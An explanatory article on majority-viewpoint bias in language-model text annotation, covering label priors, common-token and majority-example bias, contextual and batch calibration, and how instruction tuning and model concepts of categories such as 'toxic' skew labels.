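# Majority-viewpoint bias when language models label people, roles and narratives

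## What it means for a language model to favour the majority when it labels people

Text annotation means attaching a label from a defined scheme to a piece of text. A political scientist might mark which parliamentary speeches concern taxes, and a company might mark which comments on its site are offensive. People did this by hand for decades, but large language models now do much of it. These models learn to predict words from enormous collections of text, in which some groups, categories and storylines take up far more space than others. Majority-viewpoint bias is a systematic tendency to assign labels that fit common categories, majority opinion, majority groups or dominant narratives more often than the texts warrant. Whether a model has this bias depends a good deal on which of these majorities one means.

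### From a text to a label

Take an invented news item:

> A man who had entered the country without papers pulled two children from a burning flat on Mill Street on Sunday night. Officer Clare Dunn, the first to reach the scene, held him for six hours while colleagues checked his identity. Police released him without charge.

To annotate it, someone first needs a scheme, which is a list of permitted labels with their definitions. Researchers usually write this up as a codebook. In *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives*, Das, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) sorted the characters in American news about immigration and gun control into heroes, victims, threats and neutral figures, as one step in a longer pipeline for finding recurring storylines. The annotator, human or machine, also needs an instruction. In this study, the annotator had to judge only by how the text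 portrays a character, and to pick the most prominent role where several fit. The output was one line per character. For Mill Street it might read "man: immigrant, hero" and "Officer Dunn: law enforcement, neutral". Das and colleagues used an open model from 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, to produce such lines zero-shot, meaning from the written instruction with no worked examples.

The choice of label depends heavily on the definition. In the body of their paper, they define a hero as an agent who drives a positive outcome, which fits the man on Mill Street. The longer definition they gave the model for immigration news describes someone who courageously defends fundamental values against powerful opposition. A careful annotator could decide that a fire is not such opposition and write "neutral". Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*,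 give a similar example for "toxic". Telling another player "you are awful at this" may count as toxic in an online game but fall outside a hate-speech definition because it targets no protected group.

Human coding teams are slow and expensive. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) describes how trained people read every text, apply the categories and negotiate the cases on which they differ. Haman found that several models could code 50,000 short posts for a few dollars, and that the best cheap models matched the reference labels about 97 to 99% of the time. But the test covered only clear cases. Haman kept a synthetic post only if three stronger models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) all agreed on its label, and then checked the labels by hand. This excluded contested posts, where a lean towards the majority would matter most.

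Public bodies have the same incentive. The British government's tool Consult sorts free-text answers to public consultations into themes. In a review of the water industry, it processed more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison favours the tool, because matching either of two groups is easier than matching a particular one. F1 scores give a fairer comparison. They combine how many of the assigned labels were right with how many of the right labels were assigned. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against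 each other. By July 2026 demand exceeded capacity, and the UK government's *Consult* (2026) page offered a waiting list ahead of a full rollout in 2027.

Recent models are good annotators by the usual measure, agreement with human coders. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one concept from each of 14 political science studies, drew 100 texts per study, and applied identical codebooks with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. All three, who were PhD students, independently coded the same texts. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On the seven tasks where the humans agreed more, their agreement with one another averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. On the seven harder tasks, the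 humans averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The texts that divided the humans also tended to divide the models.

The concern that a model favours the majority is narrower than the concern that it labels badly. A model can agree with people as often as they agree with one another and still make most of its mistakes in one direction.

### Four things that "majority" can mean

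The simplest kind of majority is the label that occurs most often in a dataset or in the training text. Favouring it is a problem because an annotator can score well just by choosing it most of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 10% of texts. Two annotators who each apply the rare label to a random 10% of the texts will still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 87%, α is only about 0.28 (1 − 0.13/0.18), because they disagree on 13% of texts and would disagree on 18% by chance. Nakamura and colleagues found this pattern in four of their studies, where fewer than 14% of labels were positive. Raw agreement exceeded 85%, but α stayed below 0.45.

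In *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026) searched Reddit for counter-stories, which are personal stories that challenge a racial stereotype. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 1,312 of them among 6,538 comments. An annotator who always answered "no" would match 80% of those labels but find no counter-stories. Sonnet did not default to "no" in this way. On a sample of 100 comments, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 86% of the time, compared with 82% agreement among the humans.

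An item's majority label is the one most of its human annotators chose, and it may well be a rare category. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each marked as hate speech, offensive or normal. The three were not unanimous on 48.7% of the training posts. The usual practice is to take a majority vote, which turns a 2–1 split into one "true" label and discards the third opinion. Carelessness does not seem to explain the splits between "hate speech" and "offensive", because annotators who chose different labels had often highlighted much the same words as their reason.

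A majority group is the larger or socially dominant demographic group in a population. Its members may view a text differently from the people the text describes. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) focuses on statements that target a group whose members make up a small part of the annotator pool. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that aggregated labels are closer to the opinions of White annotators than to those of Black annotators, who are scarce in typical pools.

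The majority label depends on who did the annotating, so it need not match the majority group's view. A project that recruits most of its annotators from a minority will produce majority labels that express the minority's view. Tests of models can depend on the mix of annotators in the same way. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a proposed test of whether a model can stand in for human annotators, includes a simulation with a larger and a smaller group of annotators who hold different perspectives. A model that followed the larger group passed at high rates, and one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool. However, models don't always miss minority views. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that under common conditions models can predict a subgroup's average opinion better than human annotators can, including annotators from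 that subgroup.

Finally, the dominant narrative is the account of an issue that appears most often in mainstream text, including who is cast in which role. Gunturi and colleagues borrow the idea of "majoritarian stories" from critical race theory. These stories present assumptions about marginalised groups as natural or self-evident. *Threats, victims, or heroes?* (Gonçalves and David, 2025) found more negative than positive framing of migration in conservative news from both Britain and Brazil.

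An article can contradict the dominant narrative on its subject. *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (Otmakhova and Frermann, 2025) discusses one such article, about climate change and animals. The familiar narrative casts animals as victims and humans as villains, but this article claims that the animals are doing fine and casts sceptical scientists as heroes and environmental activists as villains. An annotator who supplied the familiar roles would mislabel it, even if the familiar account is sound climate science, because a role label records how a text portrays people, regardless of whether the text is right. The viewpoint displaced here would be climate denial, so displaced viewpoints do not always belong to marginalised people.

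In the Mill Street example, the four can each lead to a different label. Suppose the item belongs to a dataset of 1,000 labelled characters of all kinds, and "victim" is the most frequent label. Five people annotate the item. Three of them are migrants, and they call the man a hero. The other two, like most of the population, were born in the country. They call him neutral, as do native-born readers in a larger survey. Most mainstream coverage of illegal entry casts the migrant as a threat and the officer as a hero.

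| Meaning of "majority" | What one counts | Label for the man |
|---|---|---|
| Commonest category | Labels across the whole dataset | Victim |
| Majority label | The five annotators of this item | Hero |
| Majority group's view | Native-born readers | Neutral |
| Dominant narrative | Roles in mainstream coverage of illegal entry | Threat |

A model that returns "hero" has matched the majority label and nothing else in the table. A model that returns "victim" may be favouring the most common category, or it may have given weight to the six hours in custody, and we can't tell which from a single label. Each kind of majority bias needs different evidence. To check whether a model favours the most common category, one can compare its label totals with careful human totals. A claim that it favours majority groups requires knowing who the annotators were, and a claim that it favours dominant narratives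 requires texts that reverse the usual roles.

### The concern about media narratives

In the ethics section of their April 2026 paper, Das and colleagues warn of "bias amplification through probabilistic pattern reinforcement". They argue that models predict from statistical regularities in training data, which can systematically favour dominant cultural perspectives over marginal ones when a model assigns roles or identifies common storylines. The model may then repeatedly assign certain demographic groups the same role and amplify mainstream framings at the expense of minority ones, and labelling thousands of documents could entrench both patterns.

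Das and colleagues raised this bias as a risk but did not test for it. Their experiments do not compare errors across demographic groups, or between articles that follow the usual storyline and articles that reverse it. Human annotators did score the model's character labels on five yes-or-no criteria, including whether the role was correct. The average scores were decent, at 4.0 out of 5 for immigration and 4.73 for gun control, but they combine all five criteria and so cannot show whether the wrong roles favoured the majority view. Das and colleagues recommend bias audits and limiting the method mainly to academic research and media literacy.

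The concern is about majority groups and dominant narratives. Showing that models overuse "victim" for characters of every kind would be a finding about common categories, but it would do little to confirm or refute this concern. Casanova and colleagues raise a related concern, that a model's built-in understanding of a word like "toxic" may skew towards the majority interpretation. Their experiments, on nine models and five datasets, examined how well models applied each dataset's own definition, not whether the errors favoured the majority interpretation.

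### When a lean becomes a bias

Favouring the common label is often sensible. Suppose 100 reports are too short to show whether the migrant is a hero or a victim, but the full stories would reveal 70 victims and 30 heroes. An annotator who always writes "victim" is right 70 times. One who assigns the labels at random in the correct proportions is right about 58 times (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). "Victim" is the best guess for any single report, so a model guesses well if its label prior (the probability it gives a label before it considers the particular text) leads it to choose "victim".

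The labels now total 100 victims and no heroes. This doesn't matter to an editor who wants a best guess about one report, but it misleads a researcher who wants to know how often the press portrays migrants as heroes. The researcher would get 0%, when the full stories would have given 30%.

A model's lean towards the majority becomes a bias when its labels depart from what the texts, or the relevant people, support, and the errors run in one direction. If an annotator labels ten heroes as victims and ten victims as heroes, the totals stay the same, but if it labels twenty heroes as victims, it counts twenty too many victims and twenty too few heroes.

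What counts as support for a label depends on the kind of label. The text and the codebook supply most of the support for a story role. They cannot do so for "offensive", because the same words offend some readers and not others, so someone has to decide whose judgment the label should record. Fleisig and colleagues argue that members of the targeted group are usually well placed to judge, because they are the people harmed and have the most relevant experience of that harm.

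Some texts have no single right label. Nakamura and colleagues point out that when careful humans disagree about a text, a model that disagrees with one of them is not necessarily wrong. The disagreement may come from an unclear codebook. In one of their tasks, a clearer codebook raised human agreement from about 0.27 to 0.64. Where readers still disagree with a clearer codebook, the fairer standard is the label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label. Suppose that for each of 100 items, 60% of readers would choose "hero" and 40% "neutral". A model that labels all 100 "hero" matches the majority every time but erases the minority reading from the dataset.

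In the Mill Street example, the label "threat" would probably be a mistake, since the text describes a rescue and a release without charge. One such mistake is weak evidence of bias. The evidence would be much stronger if, across many similar items, the model labelled migrants who rescue people as threats but labelled citizens who did the same thing, described in the same words, as heroes.

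## How frequencies in text become a preference for common labels

Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting it to give more probability to the token (a word or a piece of one) that actually came next. Continuations that often follow a certain kind of passage therefore get high probabilities after passages of that kind. Researchers can use these probabilities to label text. When a researcher places the Mill Street item in a prompt that ends with "The man's role in this story is", the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The researcher's software can then compare the probabilities of "hero", "victim", "threat" and "neutral", or let the model write its answer.

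### Prior odds and evidence

Those probabilities depend partly on the text and partly on the label prior. For any two labels, Bayes' rule describes how the two ought to combine:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the text is if one label is right than if the other is. Suppose a model's prior odds are 9 to 1 for "victim" over "hero", and a rescue like the one on Mill Street is four times as probable in a story about a hero as in one about a victim. The odds become 9 to 4, so "victim" still has a probability of 9/13, or 69%. With even prior odds, "hero" would have a probability of 80%.

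A prior of 9 to 1 against "hero" does little harm when the text is clear. If the evidence favors "hero" by 100 to 1, that label still has a 92% probability. But if the evidence favors it by less than 9 to 1, the common label remains more probable, so the prior does most of its harm in ambiguous texts.

Models don't carry out this multiplication explicitly, but it is a useful description, especially in logarithms, where the product becomes a sum and the prior becomes a constant added to every item's score. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found roughly this in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. With one prompt for sorting film reviews, GPT-3 could separate good reviews from bad ones, but its scores for "Positive" were all too high, so the usual rule of picking whichever label has more than 50% chose "Positive" too often. Raising the cut-off to 68% brought accuracy to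 94%.

### Choosing the most probable label

When software always chooses the model's most probable label, a modest preference for that label becomes a total one, as with the 100 short reports earlier. If a model assigns "victim" a probability of 70% and "hero" 30% for each of 1,000 ambiguous items, the software labels all 1,000 "victim".

One alternative is to sample each label at random according to its probability. This yields about 700 victims and 300 heroes, but with more mistakes on individual items. A researcher who needs only totals can add up the probabilities instead, which gives exactly 700 and 300. Both methods assume that 70/30 was a fair reading of the texts.

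They also assume that the model's probabilities still reflect its uncertainty, but in instruct models those probabilities often don't. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time. Across their tests, the top answer was at least 40 times as probable as the second, and sometimes more than a million times. Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities before sampling, couldn't fix this. In the extreme cases, a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the service allows at most 2.

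Yet GPT-4o could describe the split correctly when Jang and colleagues asked for the whole distribution in one answer. This also worked, though less well, for 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The researchers first had the model answer as 100 invented respondents with realistic demographics. When they repeated the questions 50 times as a check, 57% of the respondent–question pairs produced the same answer every time. To match the real survey, 46% of the pooled answers would have had to change. When the researchers instead asked the model once for the percentages, the figure was 22%.

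These studies used surveys and artificial lotteries, not annotation, but a researcher who reruns GPT-4o on an ambiguous news story, hoping the spread of labels will reflect the ambiguity, would probably run into the same problem. Newer models also have it. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including Gemini 3.1, Claude 4.6 and Qwen 3.6, and found that nearly all of them settled on one option in several tasks about social identity. Most also favoured option C because of its letter alone.

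### Label words, examples and length

Word frequency was an obvious candidate for the source of the prior, and Zhao and colleagues tested it in 2021 with DBPedia, a dataset that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 topics of equal size. GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the 14 topics, GPT-3 tended to choose a label more often the more common its name was on the web, with a correlation of 0.67. They called this common token bias. Because the bias depends on a category's name, renaming the category can change how many texts the model assigns to it, even if the definition stays the same.

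The examples in a prompt can also bias a model's labels. Researchers often show a model a few labelled texts before the one they want labelled, and GPT-3 tended to repeat whichever label was most common among them. Zhao and colleagues named this "majority label bias", but "majority-example bias" is clearer here because the majority is among the prompt's examples, not among human annotators. On DBPedia, average accuracy fell from 36% with no examples to 26% with one, because the model kept repeating that example's topic. The order of the examples also mattered. After three positive reviews followed by one negative review, a small version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

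Label length is a less obvious source of bias. When software scores a label of several tokens, it multiplies their probabilities, and each extra factor below 1 makes the product smaller, so "law enforcement officer" starts at a disadvantage against "hero". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B heavily overpredicted short topic names such as "Health" and "Sports" on a set of Yahoo questions.

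The usual fix is to average over the tokens by taking the nth root of the product of their probabilities, where n is the number of tokens in the label. But this favours long labels whose endings are predictable. Suppose a one-token label has probability 0.30, and a two-token label has 0.10 for its first token and 0.99 for its second. The two-token label's full probability is 0.099, but its square root is 0.315, so it scores higher than the one-token label. In the Yahoo test, averaging led the model to overpredict "Business & Finance", because "Finance" is nearly certain after "Business &".

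### Dividing out the lean

If the lean is constant, researchers can try to measure and remove it. Zhao and colleagues did this with contextual calibration. They ran the same prompt with a content-free input, such as "N/A", in place of the text, so any preference for a label could not be due to the text. In a sentiment prompt with one positive and one negative example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 62% probability of being positive. The correction divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

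Suppose a model assigns a news item probabilities of 0.60 for "victim" and 0.40 for "hero", and assigns 0.75 and 0.25 when "N/A" replaces the item. Calibration divides the first pair by the second, which gives 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for "victim" and 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for "hero". These rescale to 0.33 and 0.67, so the label changes from "victim" to "hero". The model's prior odds were 3 to 1 for "victim", and the news item reduced them to 1.5 to 1, so the item counted as 2-to-1 evidence for "hero". Calibration keeps that evidence but replaces the model's prior with even odds.

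The method improved the average accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points, but it was built for labels of one token. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense extended it to longer labels, it overcorrected. Long labels had such small content-free probabilities that dividing by them made most predictions long labels. Their method, normalised contextual calibration, first averages over the tokens and then divides by the content-free result. They tested it on eight datasets of topics, sentiments and customer requests, and scored it by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones.

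With five examples in the prompt, the method raised the average score for Llama 3.1 8B to 63.5, from 54.7 with the next-best method. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B rose from 57.6 to 64.5, so it still needed correction. But on the two datasets with the fewest categories, the method usually did worse than raw probabilities. On one of these, a five-point sentiment scale, the 70B model's score fell from 48.0 to 37.8. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think this is because the five examples already covered the full set of labels, so the model needed no further correction. The method may therefore help less in social annotation, because codebook prompts normally list the permitted labels and the prompts in their tests deliberately did not. The method also requires the probability of every label, which many commercial services don't provide.

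In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (October 2026), Guo and Yuan tested both methods on harder cases, in which a model gives nearly the same label whatever the text. They used five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Two, from the Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 families, write from left to right. The other three are diffusion models, which fill in blanked-out words over several passes. Guo and Yuan kept the examples balanced between two classes and varied the pair of words used as labels.

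The results depended heavily on the choice of label words. With the arbitrary labels "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" almost every time. Meaningful labels also failed. Given "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3.5 answered "unsafe" for at least 97% of the texts in every condition with four or more examples, though half the texts were safe. Of the 20 pairs, only "strong" and "weak" worked for all five models. Accuracy cannot distinguish a model that always gives the same answer from one that guesses at random, because both score 50% on a balanced test.

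Their results also weaken the word-frequency explanation. In 33 of 45 collapsed cases, the label that took over was the one the model already favoured when given no examples. But in the 14 cases where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other in ordinary text, the more common word took over only 7 times, no more often than chance would predict. So models have label priors that predict their errors, but those priors can't be inferred from word counts. With four labels instead of two, even the model's own prior predicted the dominant label only 33% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

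Contextual calibration repaired 16 of the 45 cases, and the normalised version repaired none of the 15 on which Guo and Yuan tried it. Contextual calibration seems to fail because "N/A" is a poor substitute for a real text. Among the most severe collapses, it never worked when the lean on content-free inputs was less than 55% of the average lean on real sentences. Batch calibration, which subtracts the average score of all the texts in the dataset, restored a balance between the labels in all 45 cases and good accuracy in 36. With four labels, it repaired 92% of collapsed cases, while contextual calibration repaired 5.5%.

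However, the test texts were evenly split between the labels, which makes subtracting the average score safe. In a collection where 90% of the migrants really are victims, the average score for "victim" is high partly because the texts support that label. Subtracting it would remove some of the evidence along with the bias.

### Larger models and instruction tuning

Majority-example bias shrinks a great deal as models improve. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) covers models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning. Each model labelled film reviews after seeing four examples, with every unbalanced mix of labels. The researchers measured how strongly the answers followed the more common label using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Before instruction tuning, it was 0.33 for the smaller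 model and 0.12 for the larger one. After tuning, it was 0.04 and 0.01.

That nearly cures one of these biases in one family of models, but the result doesn't extend to the other biases. The Salamandra team chose not to test common token bias, and after instruction tuning the models copied the examples less but gave more stereotyped answers on a different task. That task asked about pairs of people from different social groups, and the text gave too little information, so the right answer was "unknown". For the 7-billion-parameter model, the surplus of stereotyped over counter-stereotyped answers rose from 8% of questions to 15% after tuning. In a version adapted to Spain, it rose from 6% to 22%.

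Guo and Yuan also found the opposite for one diffusion model. On news topics with natural label names, its chat-tuned version collapsed in 26 of 45 conditions and its base version in 11. These results don't show how large label priors are in the best models of late 2026, which researchers have tested much less closely. Claude Sonnet 4.6's success at finding counter-stories on Reddit suggests that strong models don't necessarily default to the common answer.

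Instruction tuning can also make a model's answers more extreme, which is separate from which way they lean. Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruct versions on tasks that specified how often each answer should appear. They measured the average gap between the requested and actual shares on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). The gap was larger in the instruct versions, rising from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. A tuned model may therefore have a weaker prior than its base version but still be more consistent in giving ambiguous texts a single label.

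### How a taste for familiar text sharpens the lean

One possible source of this sharpening is the human ratings of answers that developers often use to train a model after basic instruction tuning. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters reward text partly because it is familiar, an effect they call typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people like what they have encountered before and more readily believe what is easy to process.

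A test of this idea used 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset of ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The test measured how typical each answer was by the probability that a base model assigned to it. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where 0 would mean no effect.

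In their model of training, the final probability of an answer y is proportional to

(base probability of y)^γ × exp(quality of y / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

α is the weight raters give to typicality, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its base version. If α is above zero, γ is above 1. When two answers are equally good, the quality terms cancel and training raises their odds to the power γ. If γ is 2, base odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, so the more common answer's probability rises from 70% to 84%. If γ is 5, it rises to 99%. When one answer is clearly better, the quality term can outweigh this effect.

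The mathematics would also apply to labels, and two labels are nearly tied when an item is ambiguous. But Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on creative writing, simulated dialogue and open-ended questions, so applying their result to annotation is an inference.

Typicality bias can't be the only cause either. Jang and colleagues tested a Mistral model that its developers say was tuned on sample answers, without human ratings, and it still became worse at varying its answers. In OLMo-2, whose intermediate versions are public, the gap grew at every stage of training, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after training on sample answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after a last round of reinforcement learning.

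Other work disagrees about which stage of training reduces diversity. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites an experiment by Liu in which training on sample answers preserved diversity and preference training reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage that reduces diversity most differs between model families, and that some models' answers vary too much. We can safely conclude only that later training often strengthens an existing bias, and that raters' preference for familiar answers is one plausible reason.

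Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers with their probabilities. When they asked models to name an American state, California and Texas kept coming up. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution, its probabilities were close to the frequencies of the state names in a large collection of training text. This method helps with variety but only partly solves the problem for annotation. It may undo the sharpening, but it leaves the frequencies of the training text in place, and those may be the source of the bias.

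### When it is right to use the base rate

The best objection to all these corrections is that the prior may match the base rate, the true share of each label in the dataset. If it does, and the aim is to label as many items correctly as possible, the objection is sound, as the 100 short reports showed.

An example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose each of 1,000 texts contains one clue that points to the correct label 80% of the time, the same 4-to-1 evidence as before. Two models label the texts, one with prior odds of 9 to 1 for "victim" and the other with even odds. The table compares them on a dataset of 900 victims and 100 heroes and on one with 500 of each.

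| Method | 900 victims, 100 heroes | 500 victims, 500 heroes |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable label, 9-to-1 prior | 900 correct, 0 heroes counted | 500 correct, 0 heroes counted |
| Most probable label, even prior | 800 correct, 260 heroes counted | 800 correct, 500 heroes counted |
| Sum of probabilities, 9-to-1 prior | 100 heroes counted | 167 heroes counted |
| Sum of probabilities, even prior | 356 heroes counted | 500 heroes counted |

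On the first dataset, the model with the 9-to-1 prior makes 100 mistakes, compared with 200 for the other model. But it identifies none of the heroes, so a researcher who needs totals would do better to add up the probabilities, which gives the correct total of 100.

On the second dataset, the same prior is wrong. The model gets only half of the labels right, when following the clue would have got 80%. Adding up its probabilities gives 167 heroes instead of 500, so keeping the probabilities doesn't correct a mistaken prior. GPT-3 had this problem on a real dataset, DBPedia, where it preferred "book" to "artist" although the topics were equally common. The same could easily happen with a collection of local newspapers, or of posts by migrants themselves, if its mix of roles differs from that of the model's training text.

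An even prior can also mislead. In the first dataset, which has 100 heroes, using one gives a count of 260, or 356 if one adds up the probabilities. Contextual calibration has this weakness because it assumes that the labels are equally common. A researcher who knows the true shares can correct for it by multiplying the calibrated odds by the odds in the dataset. In the earlier example, calibration gave odds of 2 to 1 for "hero". If victims outnumber heroes by 4 to 1 in the dataset, the final odds are 2 to 1 for "victim". Often, though, the purpose of the study is to find the true shares, and the researcher then needs people to label a random sample of the texts.

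## When prior knowledge overrides the instructions or the text

Precise definitions and clear textual evidence do not always outweigh a model's label prior. During training, a model learns a meaning for categories such as "toxic", which it can apply instead of the researcher's definition. It also learns a good deal about famous people, parties and companies, and can label them based on that information rather than the evidence in the document.

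### The model's own idea of a category

A codebook usually narrows the meaning of an everyday word. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warned that a model may label by the broader everyday meaning it learned in training, even when the full codebook is in its prompt.

In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) measured how much a model's concept of toxicity, hate speech or offensive language differs from a dataset's. They tested nine models from 2023 to early 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and several Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, on six datasets of labelled online comments. Each dataset has its own definition of what it labels.

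Casanova and colleagues call their measure Definition-Specific Familiarity. A researcher first asks the model to describe in its own words what content qualifies as, say, toxic. A sentence encoder then turns this description and the dataset's official definition into two lists of numbers that represent their meanings. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which approaches 1 as the passages get closer in meaning. Casanova and colleagues averaged the scores from six encoders so that the result wouldn't depend on any one of them. The measure needs no labelled texts, so a researcher can compare models before paying for annotation.

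Across 54 pairs of a model and a dataset, the score correlated with accuracy at 0.74. Much of that correlation came from differences between datasets. Six of the models averaged 90% accuracy on a Twitter dataset whose definition was close to their own descriptions, and 71% on a forum dataset whose definition was further away, but the forum comments may have been harder to label. After removing the differences between datasets, Casanova and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.62), so the score accounts for about a sixth of the remaining variation in accuracy.

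They also checked whether the models did better on texts they had memorised. They gave each model the first 40% of a comment and compared its continuation with the real ending. By three measures, the models that reproduced more text were no more accurate. On two other tasks, detecting irony and detecting subjective sentences, Definition-Specific Familiarity again correlated with accuracy, at 0.34 across 18 pairs.

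This is decent evidence that a model's concept affects how well it labels, but it is only a correlation. A more capable model might write a description closer to the official definition and also label better for unrelated reasons.

### Errors that survive a better prompt

If a model starts with the wrong concept, a better prompt ought to help. Casanova and colleagues first gave each model only the category's name, and then added definitions, worked examples or both. They tracked two rates:

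- The rescue rate is the share of initially wrong labels that become right with the fuller prompt.
- The corruption rate is the share of initially right labels that become wrong.

The overall rescue rate was 34.8%, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B. At least half of the prompts behind this figure deliberately contained a definition from another dataset, so the rate might be much higher with the correct definition alone.

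It probably didn't. The correct definition changed 11.3% of labels and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. With only two possible labels, every change either fixes a mistake or creates one. Out of 1,000 texts, 113 labels changed and the number of correct labels rose by 17, so about 65 changes fixed mistakes and 48 created them. The models started with 197 mistakes, so the rescue rate was about 33%. The corruption rate was about 6%, but the overall gain was small because that rate applied to four times as many texts.

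The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and their confident mistakes were the hardest to fix. Fuller prompts corrected 51.8% of mistakes made with confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90. Casanova and colleagues call this resistance decision stickiness. They then tried to correct a sample of mistakes from six of the models over three turns, first adding examples, then the correct definition, then a request to reconsider. This corrected 18.7% of the sample, and 8.5% of the confident mistakes. The models were shown their previous answers at each turn, which may have made them more likely to repeat those answers.

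However, the definitions did affect the models' labels. When Casanova and colleagues swapped in a narrow definition that required an attack on someone's identity, the models applied the label too rarely, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With the broadest definitions, they applied it too often, by 9 to 13 points. Average confidence barely changed: it was 87.0 with no definition, 88.1 with the correct one and between 85.0 and 90.6 with the wrong ones. A researcher who pastes in the wrong definition therefore can't tell from the confidence scores. The models' confidence may still be reasonable, because a model can be sure how a definition applies to a comment without knowing that the researcher meant a different one.

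The definition for hate speech in comments on Fox News stories averaged 82.6% accuracy on the texts for which it was wrong, while the correct definitions averaged 82.0%. This comparison favors the wrong definition because the first average leaves out the Fox News comments, for which the definition was correct and which were among the hardest texts.

Models also follow instructions only partly in political event coding, where the label records what one actor did to another. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, 2026) tested four open models. Their average macro F1 rose from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633 with enriched guidance. But reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of the labels on a subset of 312 examples.

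He also reassigned the label names to different definitions. In a codebook for story roles, this would mean defining "hero" as a person who suffers harm and "victim" as one who drives a good outcome, so an annotator who follows the definitions would call the injured person a hero. Performance was low, which suggests that the names carried much of the meaning. The test is harsh, since people would also make mistakes with such a codebook and no researcher would write one. But it can reveal a reliance on names that ordinary accuracy scores don't show, because the name and the definition normally point to the same label.

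Departures from a codebook can come from the examples in the prompt rather than the model's training. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) describes a British manifesto sentence whose correct label was market regulation. A Mistral model chose economic growth, the label of the most similar example in the prompt.

### Whether the model's concept is the majority's

These experiments show that models resist correction, but not that the concept behind the resistance is the majority's. Definition-Specific Familiarity compares a model's description with a dataset's definition, and neither is a survey of what most people mean by "toxic". The model's concept could come from common usage on the web, from the raters who judged its answers, or from its developer's content policy. Casanova and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate deliberate safety constraints from limits of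 ability, or tell which stage of training produced the concept.

A direct test would need human judgments from both a majority and a minority group. Researchers could give the model the minority's definition and check whether its remaining errors matched the majority's labels more often than expected by chance. If the errors matched neither group's labels, the model would be failing to follow the definition but not biased towards the majority.

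Some apparent errors that resist correction may also be mistakes in the reference labels. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that published reference sets can contain errors, or follow conventions that nobody could work out from the written rules. The labels in the main forum dataset have a known tendency to mark African American English as toxic. A model that correctly left such a comment unflagged would be counted as wrong, and as resistant to correction if it kept its answer. Casanova and colleagues repeated the analysis on a dataset built to reduce this bias. Rescue rates were still only 25% to 38%, so this bias cannot explain the whole result.

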